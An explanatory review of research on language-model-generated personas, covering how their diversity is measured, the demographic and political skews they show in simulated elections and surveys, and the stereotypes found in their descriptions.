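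- the smallest distance between any two, which exposes near-duplicates
- dispersion, the size of the largest empty gap, which should be small
- KL divergence, the difference between the group's distribution and an even spread, which should also be small

A generator could score well on one measure of diversity and still produce a poor population. For example, a few extreme personas can produce a large convex hull even if there are no personas in the middle.

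The search began with three hand-written generators. One invented childhood memories that explained a person's character, and another wrote the sketches in small batches. The third picked positions on the axes in advance using quasi-random numbers, which fill a space more evenly than ordinary random ones. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the generators. Some instructions were specific, such as to create people at the extremes of every axis, while others were just requests for "a crazy idea".

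Each new program produced 25 personas per questionnaire and was scored on all six measures. Ten groups of programs evolved separately over 500 rounds, and each group kept its best program for every measure. About every eight hours, copies from the strongest groups replaced the weakest groups. The search took about three days and 25 million requests to Gemma, but the finished generators take little compute to run.

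Groups that evolved separately arrived at similar designs. Most of the best programs used quasi-random positions and replaced childhood memories with beliefs, rules of thumb and examples of behaviour. On ten questionnaires not used in the search, the best generator covered 82% of the space, compared with 44% for personas consisting only of a name.

That score partly reflects how closely the model follows its prompt. One persona from the best overall generator, Elias, is a former union electrician who lost his work to automation. His description gives his "AGI Threat Appraisal" as "sky-high at 0.91", where AGI is artificial general intelligence. The questionnaire measures this same trait, so some of the spread in the answers comes from the model following a number it was given. The search also rewarded variety only on the chosen axes, and not in other details such as names.

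### Tests against people and products

Paglieri and colleagues also compared their best generator with four alternatives on a real personality test and two fictional products. The first was "diversity prompting", in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the original program once with the same goal. The second was the Concordia generator, which writes childhood memories and comes from the library that runs the simulations. The third was a random sample from Nemotron-Personas, whose demographics come from US census data, and the fourth was names alone.

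| Method | Human personality range covered | PlateMate problems found | MoveMate problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Diversity prompting | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Concordia generator | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Names alone | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

For the personality test, the researchers gave the Big Five Inventory to 100 personas from each method and compared the results with those of 1,000 people. Other real people, scored in the same way, covered 91.1% of the human range, and even the evolved generator fell well short of that. The size of its lead over diversity prompting is also uncertain, averaging 7 percentage points across random subsamples, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.

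MoveMate is a fictional AI assistant that helps people move to London by proposing a neighbourhood at £1,800 a month, a visa checklist and a schedule. For each product, 25 personas reacted to a default plan, and the researchers repeated this ten times. A language model picked out the problems the personas raised and combined the problems from all five methods into one list. Each percentage is the share of that list that one method's personas raised. The evolved personas raised problems such as deposits due before the first salary and visa dates that clash with school enrolment.

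These are plausible problems, and a designer could check them without knowing how common they are. But the list includes only problems that simulated customers mentioned, so a problem that all five methods missed doesn't lower any method's score. Diversity prompting came within the margin of error on PlateMate. Nemotron-Personas' low score on MoveMate is unsurprising, since its personas are American and the plan is for London.

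### Does more variety make personas more realistic?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that making personas more varied also brought their distribution closer to the human one, even though they optimised for coverage and not for realistic proportions. In the personality test, 98% of the evolved personas fell within the human range, and their distribution was closer to the human one than that of any alternative. Their KL divergence from the human results, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.99, compared with 3.00 for Nemotron-Personas. The other populations were so narrow that spreading them out also made their proportions more realistic.

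But this evidence comes from a single questionnaire, and the comparison gave the evolved generator an advantage. The generator takes the axes as input, so it could aim for variety on the five traits, while the Nemotron personas were sampled at random. The Big Five Inventory was also one of the four examples used to write the training questionnaires, although the human answers were not used in the search. Those answers came from online personality tests, and the people who take them may not be typical of the public.

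To check whether the personas were believable, the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of them. The judges rated between 93.0% and 99.2% as realistic. One of the few they rejected was a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. No people judged the personas, and models may rate as realistic the same stock characters that other models tend to write. Bland personas can also get high ratings. On PlateMate, personas with only a name got the best plausibility score, 4.96 out of 5, but found the fewest problems.

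Xiao and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. They used the same inventory but compared each of the 44 answers separately with those of 2,058 people. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, covered 80% of the human range, the most of the eight models, but its answers varied along only an estimated 7.3 independent dimensions, compared with 14.4 for people's. Answers from a role-playing model made by the company MiniMax varied along an estimated 22.3 dimensions but covered only 6% of the human range. A generated population can therefore include most kinds of people and still lack the structure of human personality, and average scores on five traits would hide much of this.

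Even perfect coverage would leave the real share of each kind of person unknown.

### Cheaper remedies

The results for diversity prompting show that much of the gain doesn't require a three-day search. The easiest remedy is to reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of a prompt for metaphors on 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet prompt, the answers' embeddings varied in 120 effective dimensions instead of 44, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. Rewording a request for personas in this way might likewise make the descriptions more colourful while the personas remain similar, with product managers still recurring.

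Asking for several answers at once can reduce the repetition that comes from separate requests. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for, say, five answers with their probabilities. The reasoning is that a model asked to "tell me a joke" tends to give the most typical joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. In creative writing, this method produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as requests for a single answer did.

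Asking for probabilities as well as a list may add little variety. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers. It covered 92.8% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for a plain list and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain list and 93.8% with probabilities. The stated probabilities also can't replace population data. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked to name a US state gives California a probability of 0.25 and Alaska 0.17. Long lists also reduce quality, and generating a thousand personas in groups of five still takes 200 requests. Unless these requests continue one conversation, the model writes each group without seeing the others.

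The most dependable remedy is to choose the personas' attributes outside the model. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) generates a set of attributes from the user's settings before a model writes any prose. A developer who wants ten adults can set their ages at 18, 26, 34 and so on up to 90, which prevents the model from defaulting to 35. The evolved generators also fixed positions on the axes in advance.

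Setting attributes separately can produce odd combinations, though, and so can recombining existing personas. In *Synonymix*, Chen and Kumar (2026) split 30 model-written life stories into events and values, linked these in a network, and assembled new personas from it. They warn that this could produce a chronically ill 90-year-old who enjoys tennis. Such a person may exist, but a population with many of them would be implausible.

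Variety in the profiles can also disappear when a model plays them. Xiao and colleagues gave each persona 26 attributes and asked it to introduce itself. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% mentioned social class.

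## Who does a model invent when it is left to choose?

The people a model invents differ from the real population in consistent ways, and this skew can remain even when the personas are varied. For example, a thousand personas could all have different jobs and hobbies and still include 900 Democrats.

### From a census record to a life story

To measure the skew, Li and colleagues had language models write increasing amounts of each profile and tracked how the votes changed. For each US state, they drew 1,000 combinations of age, sex and race from Census Bureau data that show how these attributes occur together. Models then extended these records in three ways, which together with the originals made four tiers of persona.

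| Tier | What the model adds to the census record |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing |
| Objective tabular | Measurable facts such as income, education and occupation |
| Subjective tabular | The same kinds of facts, plus personality scores, ideology, party, religion and habits |
| Descriptive | A free description, with no form to fill in |

Education, occupation and income are called "objective" because of the kind of attribute they are, but the model still chooses their values. The prompt lists fixed categories for education and occupation, and the model guesses which of them fit a 40-year-old white woman in Ohio. It can give her any income from zero to a million dollars. In the subjective tier, it also picks her political party.

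Six open models wrote the profiles: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Athene, Nemotron, Qwen 2.5 and a Mistral model. Each model produced 1,000 personas per state for each of the three model-written tiers. That makes 900,000 profiles, roughly the million that Li and colleagues report. Models then voted and answered survey questions as these personas.

### The alignment score

Li and colleagues score each result with the formula

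1 − *W*(*p̂*, *p*)

where *p* is the real distribution of answers, *p̂* is the simulated one and *W* is the Wasserstein distance between them. This distance measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.

Suppose 48% of a state's voters chose the Democrat and 52% the Republican, but the simulation gives the Democrat 60%. Moving 12% of the simulated voters from the Democrat to the Republican would correct the result, so *W* is 0.12 and the score is 0.88. If every simulated voter chose the Democrat, *W* would be 0.52 and the score 0.48. When the options form a scale, *W* also depends on distance, so moving someone from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" adds more to it than moving them to "agree".

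A high score doesn't guarantee the right winner. In the same state, a simulation that gave the Democrat 51% would score 0.97 but predict the wrong winner, while one that gave the Democrat 40% would score only 0.92 but predict the right one. The score also doesn't show the direction of an error, so readers need the vote shares to detect a political lean.

### How the Democrats won every state

In the simulation that produced a Democratic landslide in 2024, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes. As the model wrote more of each profile, the vote moved further left and further from the real result. With free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state, including Wyoming, where Donald Trump actually won about 72% of the vote. The simulation was wrong by more than 20 percentage points there.

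Simulated votes for the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted from the real results in the same way, even though those results were probably in the models' training text.

Li and colleagues also had each model vote as the personas that the other models had written. The bias persisted, so it doesn't depend on a model voting as personas it wrote itself. The researchers call the bias universal, which goes too far. Four of the six models are closely related, since Athene and Nemotron are versions of Llama that other companies trained further. Another model, Yi-34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

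The prompt for the free descriptions may also contribute, because its request for a "detailed, diverse, and vivid persona" could steer a model away from people with ordinary lives and conventional opinions.

### Cars, films and 500 survey questions

The drift extends beyond elections. Li and colleagues wrote 20 questions on climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology. As the models wrote more of the profile, the personas increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, a liberal arts degree to one in science or engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

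Nobody asked real people these 20 questions, so there is no benchmark for the answers, and most Americans may in fact prefer to watch *La La Land*. But the answers show that a film studio could get a different forecast from the same model and census records just by asking for longer profiles.

The researchers compared the personas' answers with real opinions using the first 500 questions in OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The questions cover 15 topics, including race, gender, misinformation and automation. Here too, how closely the answers matched those of real people depended on the type of persona, more so on some topics than on others.

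### One set of answers, five populations

A census record still fixes a persona's age, sex, race and state. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) left all of these to the model, giving it only a set of answers to a 24-question version of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, with yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a talkative person?" Five models each received the same 826 sets of answers. For each set, they had to write a biography and fill in fields including gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

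The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers changed the answers to give every profile the highest possible score for psychoticism.

| Model | Women | Non-binary | White | Agnostic | Conservative | Non-binary, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 29.2% | 99.0% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 91.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
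| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 3.2% | 62.0% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23.2% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 0% | 99.1% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 0.4% |

Llama 3.2 3B created 826 men and GPT-3.5 created a population that was 91% women, even though both models started from the same answers. The difference must therefore come from the models. Chance can't explain it, because the shares barely changed when the researchers repeated the process ten times.

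The prompt included no country, but most personas lived in large American cities such as Chicago and San Francisco. Many worked in finance, technology or design. Amidei and colleagues report no Muslims or Jews among them. The personas' politics varied by model. GPT-4o made almost no conservatives, while Llama 3.1 70B made more conservatives than progressives.

When the personas retook the personality questionnaire, their scores were close to the ones they were generated from, so checking personality alone would have missed the skew.

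### Too young compared with whom?

Amidei and colleagues conclude that the personas are too young, with an average age of 28 to 32 depending on the model. But the experiment has no clear target population to compare them with. GPT-4o simulated the 826 sets of answers in an earlier study, using the demographics of 655 female and 171 male Spanish students with an average age of about 19. The personas are young compared with all adults, but about ten years older than those students.

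The choice of comparison group also matters for gender. Women made up 79% of the students, so GPT-3.5's 91% is closer to the student figure than GPT-4o's 26%, but further from the general population's.

The simulated answers were also unusual. Extraversion scores, which run from 0 to 6, were spread almost as widely as their average of 2.26 allows, so nearly every profile was either very quiet or very outgoing. Almost all the profiles denied ever cheating at a game or taking anything, even a pin, that belonged to someone else. The models might invent different people if given real answers, and Amidei and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment that way.

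### Four changed answers

This questionnaire measures psychoticism with six questions about whether a person worries about debt, worries about mistakes at work, would take drugs with strange effects, prefers their own way to the rules, thinks marriage is old-fashioned and believes in following society's rules. Despite the trait's name, these questions don't test for mental illness.

One of GPT-4o's personas, Alex Morgan, shows the effect. She is a 34-year-old writer in Boston, heterosexual and politically centrist. Her profile already included a preference for going her own way. Raising the score to the maximum meant changing four of her answers, on debt, drugs, marriage and mistakes. With these changes, GPT-4o produced Alex Carter, a 29-year-old freelance artist in Portland, Oregon, who is non-binary and progressive.

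Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking high psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they worry that the models treat such identities as a disorder. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o and Claude associated being non-binary with rejecting marriage and rules. The prompt describes the data only as answers given by an individual, and the changed answers portray someone unconventional rather than ill. Associating the two would still be a stereotype, of a kind that also affects the wording of personas, and it would still make a synthetic population unrepresentative. The other three models produced hardly any non-binary personas from the same answers.

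Raising neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 40%, and its share of progressives from 35% to 48%.

### Is the skew in the training text?

Researchers have suggested three main causes: the text that models learn from, later training on human preferences, and a tendency to describe people positively.

There is some evidence that training text influences political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset it examined. Models' positions on policy issues also correlated with the political balance of the data, as strongly as 0.963 for one dataset. This fits the leftward drift in the election simulations. But the comparison across training stages covers a single family of models, and it concerns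 the models' own positions, not those of the people they invent.

The explanation works less well for gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developer publishes both the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. They had the 7-billion-parameter version write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. In the example answers that OLMo 3 first learns to imitate, words for women are only 7.7% more common than words for men, and mentions of the 15 occupations mostly refer to men. The model nevertheless wrote about women more often after learning from these examples.

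Word counts can miss subtler influences, such as which people appear in stories rather than news reports, but they do show that a model does not simply reproduce the proportions in its latest training data.

### Does preference training cause it?

Comparing copies of OLMo 3 from different stages also tests the effect of the later training more directly. After its basic training, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises tasks with checkable solutions. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first of these stages as in the base model, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model wrote about women half the time, the later copies would do so 70%, 73% and 76% of the time.

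Later training increased a skew that was already in the base model. Gadhia and colleagues found that the base model made women more common than they are in US labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 occupations they first considered. Carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male, in line with old stereotypes.

Most of the increase came before preference training, when the model learned to imitate examples, and the uncertainty around the three figures is too large to show that the later stages added anything. A change of prompt may account for part of that first increase. A base model can't follow instructions, so it received the opening of a story to continue, while the later versions received a request to write one.

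Li and colleagues hoped to learn about preference training by comparing models with and without it. They describe Llama as trained only to follow instructions, but its developer, Meta, also trained it on human preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

There is better evidence that preference training makes text less varied. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models continued Reddit discussions in substantially more varied ways than their instruction-tuned versions did. However, OLMo 3's stories about workers became more varied with the later training, even as the share of women moved further from the labour statistics for most occupations.

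### The cheerful persona

Li and colleagues favour a third explanation, that personas with warm, optimistic lives give warm answers to social questions, and these tend to be the progressive ones. They ran the profiles through TextBlob, a program that rates how positive and how subjective a text is, and both ratings rose as the models wrote more. In the free descriptions of people from Florida, "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent, while words for hardship were largely missing.

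This explanation is plausible, but the evidence shows only that tone and votes shift together. To test it directly, researchers could rewrite the same profiles in a gloomier tone without changing the facts, then repeat the election.

The positive tone also appears in personas from outside the United States. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that model-generated Bangladeshi personas gave more positive answers than real people did.

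OLMo 3's stories about workers became less positive after the base stage, and they portrayed the workers less favourably. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that preference training causes the cheerfulness. However, the request to the later versions asked for the worker's challenges as well as their skills and hopes, which may have made the stories less positive. A developer who wants less cheerful personas could also ask for challenges.

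### The prompt and the voter

None of the three explanations accounts for how much the skew depends on the prompt. In *The Personality Trap*, fewer than one in a thousand of the personas generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were Christian. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), 43% of the women and 6% of the men generated by the same model were Christian. A single test therefore can't establish how religious a model's personas are in general.

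The model that answers for the personas can also have a political leaning of its own. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave a political test to 20,000 personas from Persona Hub and 20,000 from NVIDIA's census-based collection, and the two groups had broadly similar politics. The profiles evidently affected the results less than in the elections that Li and colleagues simulated.

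Even perfect persona generation would not remove every error from a simulated election, because the model can still mispredict how the personas vote. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Kang (2026) took voters' demographics from the census and their political orientation from surveys, instead of having a language model choose them. In a simulation of South Korea's 2025 presidential election, the Chinese model Qwen3 still overstated the progressive vote by 11.8 percentage points, while EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, missed by 17.2 points in the conservative direction.

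### Are newer models better?

The largest comparison across model generations doesn't show steady progress. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) prompted 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" until each had produced 10,000 personas. They measured how strongly names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with class, education, occupation and interests.

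Cao and colleagues measured how strongly personas' gender was linked to their occupation. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 if knowing a persona's gender doesn't help predict their occupation and rises towards 1 as the link gets stronger, but rescaled it so that a value above 1 means a very strong link. The average fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.95 for GPT-5. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes and represent diverse people brought no significant improvement.

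The scores show that a newer model can tie people's identities more tightly to their roles, even when the prompt asks for diversity. They don't establish whether GPT-5's personas are less realistic than GPT-4o's, because Cao and colleagues didn't compare the links with census figures. Gender and occupation are correlated in real life, so a perfect copy of the population wouldn't score zero.

GPT-5 and OLMo 3 both came out in 2025, and the results may not hold for models released since.

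### Taking the choice away

When a program draws the demographics from official statistics, most of the skew in those attributes disappears. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared the million records in NVIDIA's South Korean collection with the country's resident register for April 2026. They added up the differences across 204 combinations of sex, age group and province. Based on that total, the share of any group defined by these attributes, such as women over 70 in Busan, can be off by at most 1.81 percentage points. Measured against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, it can be off by at most 0.56 points.

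Asking a language model to generate the whole population doesn't work nearly as well. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), NVIDIA's account of the software behind its collections, a version relying on a language model alone failed to reproduce even simple population distributions. NVIDIA has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the evidence that models can often describe a distribution correctly and still fail to follow it. The missing conservatives in GPT-4o's population therefore don't mean that the model lacks information about how many exist.

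In *Anamnesis* (2026), an open-source platform for simulated surveys, base models produce life stories by freely answering interview questions. A language model then estimates each narrator's age, race, politics and other traits, and the software selects stories so that the group matches the population a researcher wants to study. If the pool contains only a few elderly conservatives, however, those few have to represent all the elderly conservatives in that population.

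## Which stereotypes appear in persona descriptions?

Census data can be used to set how many Black women a synthetic population contains, but a language model still writes their descriptions. The stereotypes in those descriptions are hard to see in a single profile but become obvious when a hundred are read together.

### Finding the words that set a group apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced the usual method in *Marked Personas*. The method builds on the linguistic distinction between marked categories, which speakers tend to name, and unmarked ones, which they take for granted. For example, American writers often mention that a person is Black but seldom that a person is white. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." and collected 2,700 personas covering 15 combinations of race and gender. They treated white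 people and men as the unmarked groups.

They then looked for words that were significantly more common in a marked group's personas than in the unmarked group's. Raw counts would give too much weight to rare words, so the method first adds the word's count in a body of background text to both sides. It then calculates

*z* = [ln(*a*₁ / (*n*₁ − *a*₁)) − ln(*a*₂ / (*n*₂ − *a*₂))] / √(1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂)

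where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the word's counts in the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the total numbers of words, all with the background included. The top line is the difference in log-odds, and the bottom line is its approximate standard error. A word counts as marked if *z* is above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The counts in this example are invented. Each group's personas contain 1,000 words, and the background text contains 2,000.

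| Word | Black personas | White personas | Background | Log-odds difference | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilience | 12 | 1 | 4 | 1.17 | 2.28 |
| smile | 12 | 8 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| banjo | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

With the background added, "resilience" accounts for 16 of 3,000 words in one set of personas and 5 of 3,000 in the other, a large enough difference to pass the test. "Banjo" appears only in the Black personas, but two mentions are too few to show a real difference. For a combined group such as Black women, a word must pass the test against both white personas and personas of men.

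In the generated personas, Asian women were "petite" and "delicate", and Latina women were "vibrant" and "curvaceous". The words "headscarf" and "religious" distinguished Middle Eastern personas, while "gender", "identity" and "norms" distinguished non-binary ones. The words for white personas mostly described eye, skin and hair colour. The method finds differences in wording, but a person still has to decide which are stereotypes, because a word like "curls" may simply describe someone's hair.

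### When praise is a stereotype

Almost all of these words are neutral or flattering, so a filter for hostile language would remove none of them. A list of stereotypes about Black Americans from earlier psychological research includes "violent" and "lazy" as well as "tall" and "athletic", but the models used only the flattering ones.

Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can stereotype. "Resilience" and "resilient" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. One resilient persona is harmless, but when the word is used mainly for these women, it becomes a stereotype of the group. The word also implies a life of hardship and makes that hardship seem normal. The researchers cite studies that link the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. Those studies concern women who live with that ideal, so the claim that generated personas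 add to the harm is an inference.

A compliment can also imply that someone is an exception to their group. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, as if independence were assumed in men.

Stereotyped personas can also skew product tests. A clinic that tries out its appointment system on simulated patients who are always resilient, for example, may hear too few complaints.

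### Caricature

A persona may differ from the default for good reasons. For example, a conservative and a liberal should disagree about taxes. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) therefore call a simulation a caricature only if it shows both individuation and exaggeration.

Individuation means that the persona's text is recognisably different from that of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the score, where 50% is the same as guessing.

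Exaggeration means that the persona's identity crowds out the topic. To measure it, the researchers constructed an axis that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, then located each text on it:

exaggeration = (*s* − *s*_topic) / (*s*_persona − *s*_topic)

Here *s* is the position of the persona's text about the topic, *s*_topic is the position of an unspecified person's text about the topic, and *s*_persona is the position of the persona's text with no topic. If *s* were 0.3, *s*_topic were −0.3 and *s*_persona were 0.5, the score would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the persona's text about the topic would be much closer to a general statement of identity than to an answer.

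GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas. In the interviews, a classifier was more than 95% accurate for every persona. When the topic was computers and electronics, the non-binary persona wrote about identity, while the unspecified person wrote about computers. On the forum, exaggeration was highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions, so developers can easily reduce it by asking specific questions.

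A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The simulated women in the forum test had low scores, yet one was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner, which fits the stereotype of women as homemakers. Because GPT-4 wrote both reference points, the score also doesn't show how real people would have answered.

### 1,512 personas and 126 people

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, compared synthetic personas with real people. The researchers asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, including their average day, values and skills. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then each answered the same questions four times in the role of each participant, with prompts that ranged from race alone to a profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.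 This produced 1,512 personas.

The table shows some of the words that distinguished each group. The last two columns compare how much the answers varied within the group when the prompt gave only race. A higher score means more variety.

| Group | Models' words | People's words | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, jazz | analytical, career, friendly | 1.39 | 1.88 |
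| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom | business, festival, native | 1.10 | 1.91 |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, anime, student | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, heritage | science, god, freedom | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| White | midwest, hiking, honesty | husband, southern, children | 1.68 | 1.92 |

The models' answers were also more positive than people's. On a scale from −1 to 1, Hispanic personas had an average sentiment of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. The models' vocabulary was more elaborate, but the flow from one sentence to the next was almost equally predictable in both sets of answers.

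Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the overall pattern "algorithmic othering" and name six harms: stereotyping, disparagement (defining people by adversity), dehumanisation (leaving out ordinary life), erasure (making members of a group interchangeable), exoticism, and poorer quality of service for minorities. These harms are the researchers' interpretation, because the audit measured the text and not its effects on anyone.

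The comparison favours the people in one respect, because the models' prompts began with a race, while the survey didn't ask participants to write as members of a racial group. A model told only to play a Hispanic woman has little else to write about. But the racially coded words persisted even when the prompts gave full profiles, and overall variety rose only from 1.62 to 1.71, still well below people's 1.91.

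The instructions asked people for at least 500 words per answer in a survey of up to 30 minutes, which would require writing 100 words a minute without a pause. If most of their answers were much shorter, length could explain part of the difference in style.

### Which differences are real?

Some differences between groups are real, and a synthetic population without them would also be wrong. If 20% of Hispanic people and 10% of white people mention family traditions when they describe themselves, a model whose personas mention them at rates of 22% and 11% is about right. A model with rates of 85% and 10% gets the direction right but makes the gap more than seven times too large, and a model with 10% for both groups misses a real difference. Given enough text, the marked-words method would flag "traditions" in both of the first two models, so the human figures are needed to tell which one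 is accurate.

The audit's human participants did differ by race, and "math" and "anime" were among the words that distinguished the Asian participants. With only 21 to 28 people in each of the five groups, a few people's interests could put a word on the list. But variety within each human group was nearly the same, from 1.86 to 1.97, while variety within the models' groups ranged from 1.10 to 1.68. The models therefore made minorities much more uniform than white people, a difference that barely exists among the participants.

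A word list is a weaker test of stereotyping, even with a human baseline. *Marked Personas* counted words from lists of racial stereotypes in generated personas and in self-descriptions by Black and white Americans. The generated personas contained more of these words. But GPT-3.5 used "tall" and "athletic" so often that its white personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did.

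### Speaking as a group or about it

*Marked Personas* used texts by participants who had also described themselves as if they belonged to the other race. The most stereotyped texts came from people imagining that they were Black. A model may learn from similar material. Writers seldom state their own race or disability, so much of the text that mentions a group comes from outsiders.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. For each of 16 identities, they compared answers from four models, including GPT-4, with answers from members of the group and from outsiders imitating members. They call it misportrayal when a model's answers are closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers.

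One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The models' answers were not closer to those of outsiders when they judged whether a message was offensive.

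The result for white people shows that misportrayal isn't limited to minorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely mention their own race, which leaves others to write about it.

The study also found flattening in all four models, meaning that their answers varied less than people's. The models' non-binary personas often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while one human participant uses both "he" and "they" and finds the matter complicated. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

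The basic training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text, doesn't fully explain why the answers are less varied than people's, though Wang and colleagues blame it. If 70% of a group would give one answer and 30% another, the model gets the best training score by assigning them probabilities of 70% and 30%, so the objective doesn't reward dropping the minority answer. Preference training is a more obvious possible cause, but one of the four models had none, and its answers were also less varied than people's.

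Identity labels may be unnecessary when the aim is only to get a wide range of reactions. For questions such as what could go wrong with a new app, random personas with pets and favourite foods produced answers at least as varied as those from personas labelled by race or gender.

### "Ms. Garcia" or "a Hispanic woman"

A developer who needs a persona of a Hispanic woman can prompt a model for one in several ways. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) combined three ways of assigning a persona with three ways of indicating its demographic group. The prompt could address the model directly ("You are…"), ask it to think of someone, or present the persona's details as an interview. It could indicate the group with a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", with form-like categories, or with a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

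Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models tested. Prompt wording also affected the language of the answers. When an English prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were mainly in a language other than English. None were with the interview format, though it didn't help in the smallest Llama model.

Wang and colleagues had already tried full names such as Darnell Pierre. The names usually brought Black personas closer to what Black participants wrote, but improved white personas less.

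Using a name rather than stating the group may reduce stereotyping partly because the model doesn't always recognize which group the name suggests. For example, a persona generated from Jeanbaptiste, a surname common among Black Americans, was a history enthusiast from Paris. In OLMo-2-7B, the model that best matched real opinions, interviews that stated the group came slightly closer to survey answers than interviews that used a name (average distances of 0.12 and 0.14).

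Lutz and colleagues treat fewer marked words as better because they think self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender alone. For a synthetic population, the better target is the difference found in real people's self-descriptions, even if it is small.

### The liberal who wants a bigger army

Stereotypes can also override details in a profile. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) used personas with an opinion that is unusual for their group, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. Many real people hold such opinions. In a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

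Seven language models wrote statements as personas whose opinions were either typical or untypical of their political, racial or gender group, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported. For political personas, 92.5% of the statements supported the assigned view when it was typical of the group. Only 75.9% did when it was untypical, and the rest supported the opposite view. The gap was smaller for race and gender, and averaged 9.7 percentage points across the three categories.

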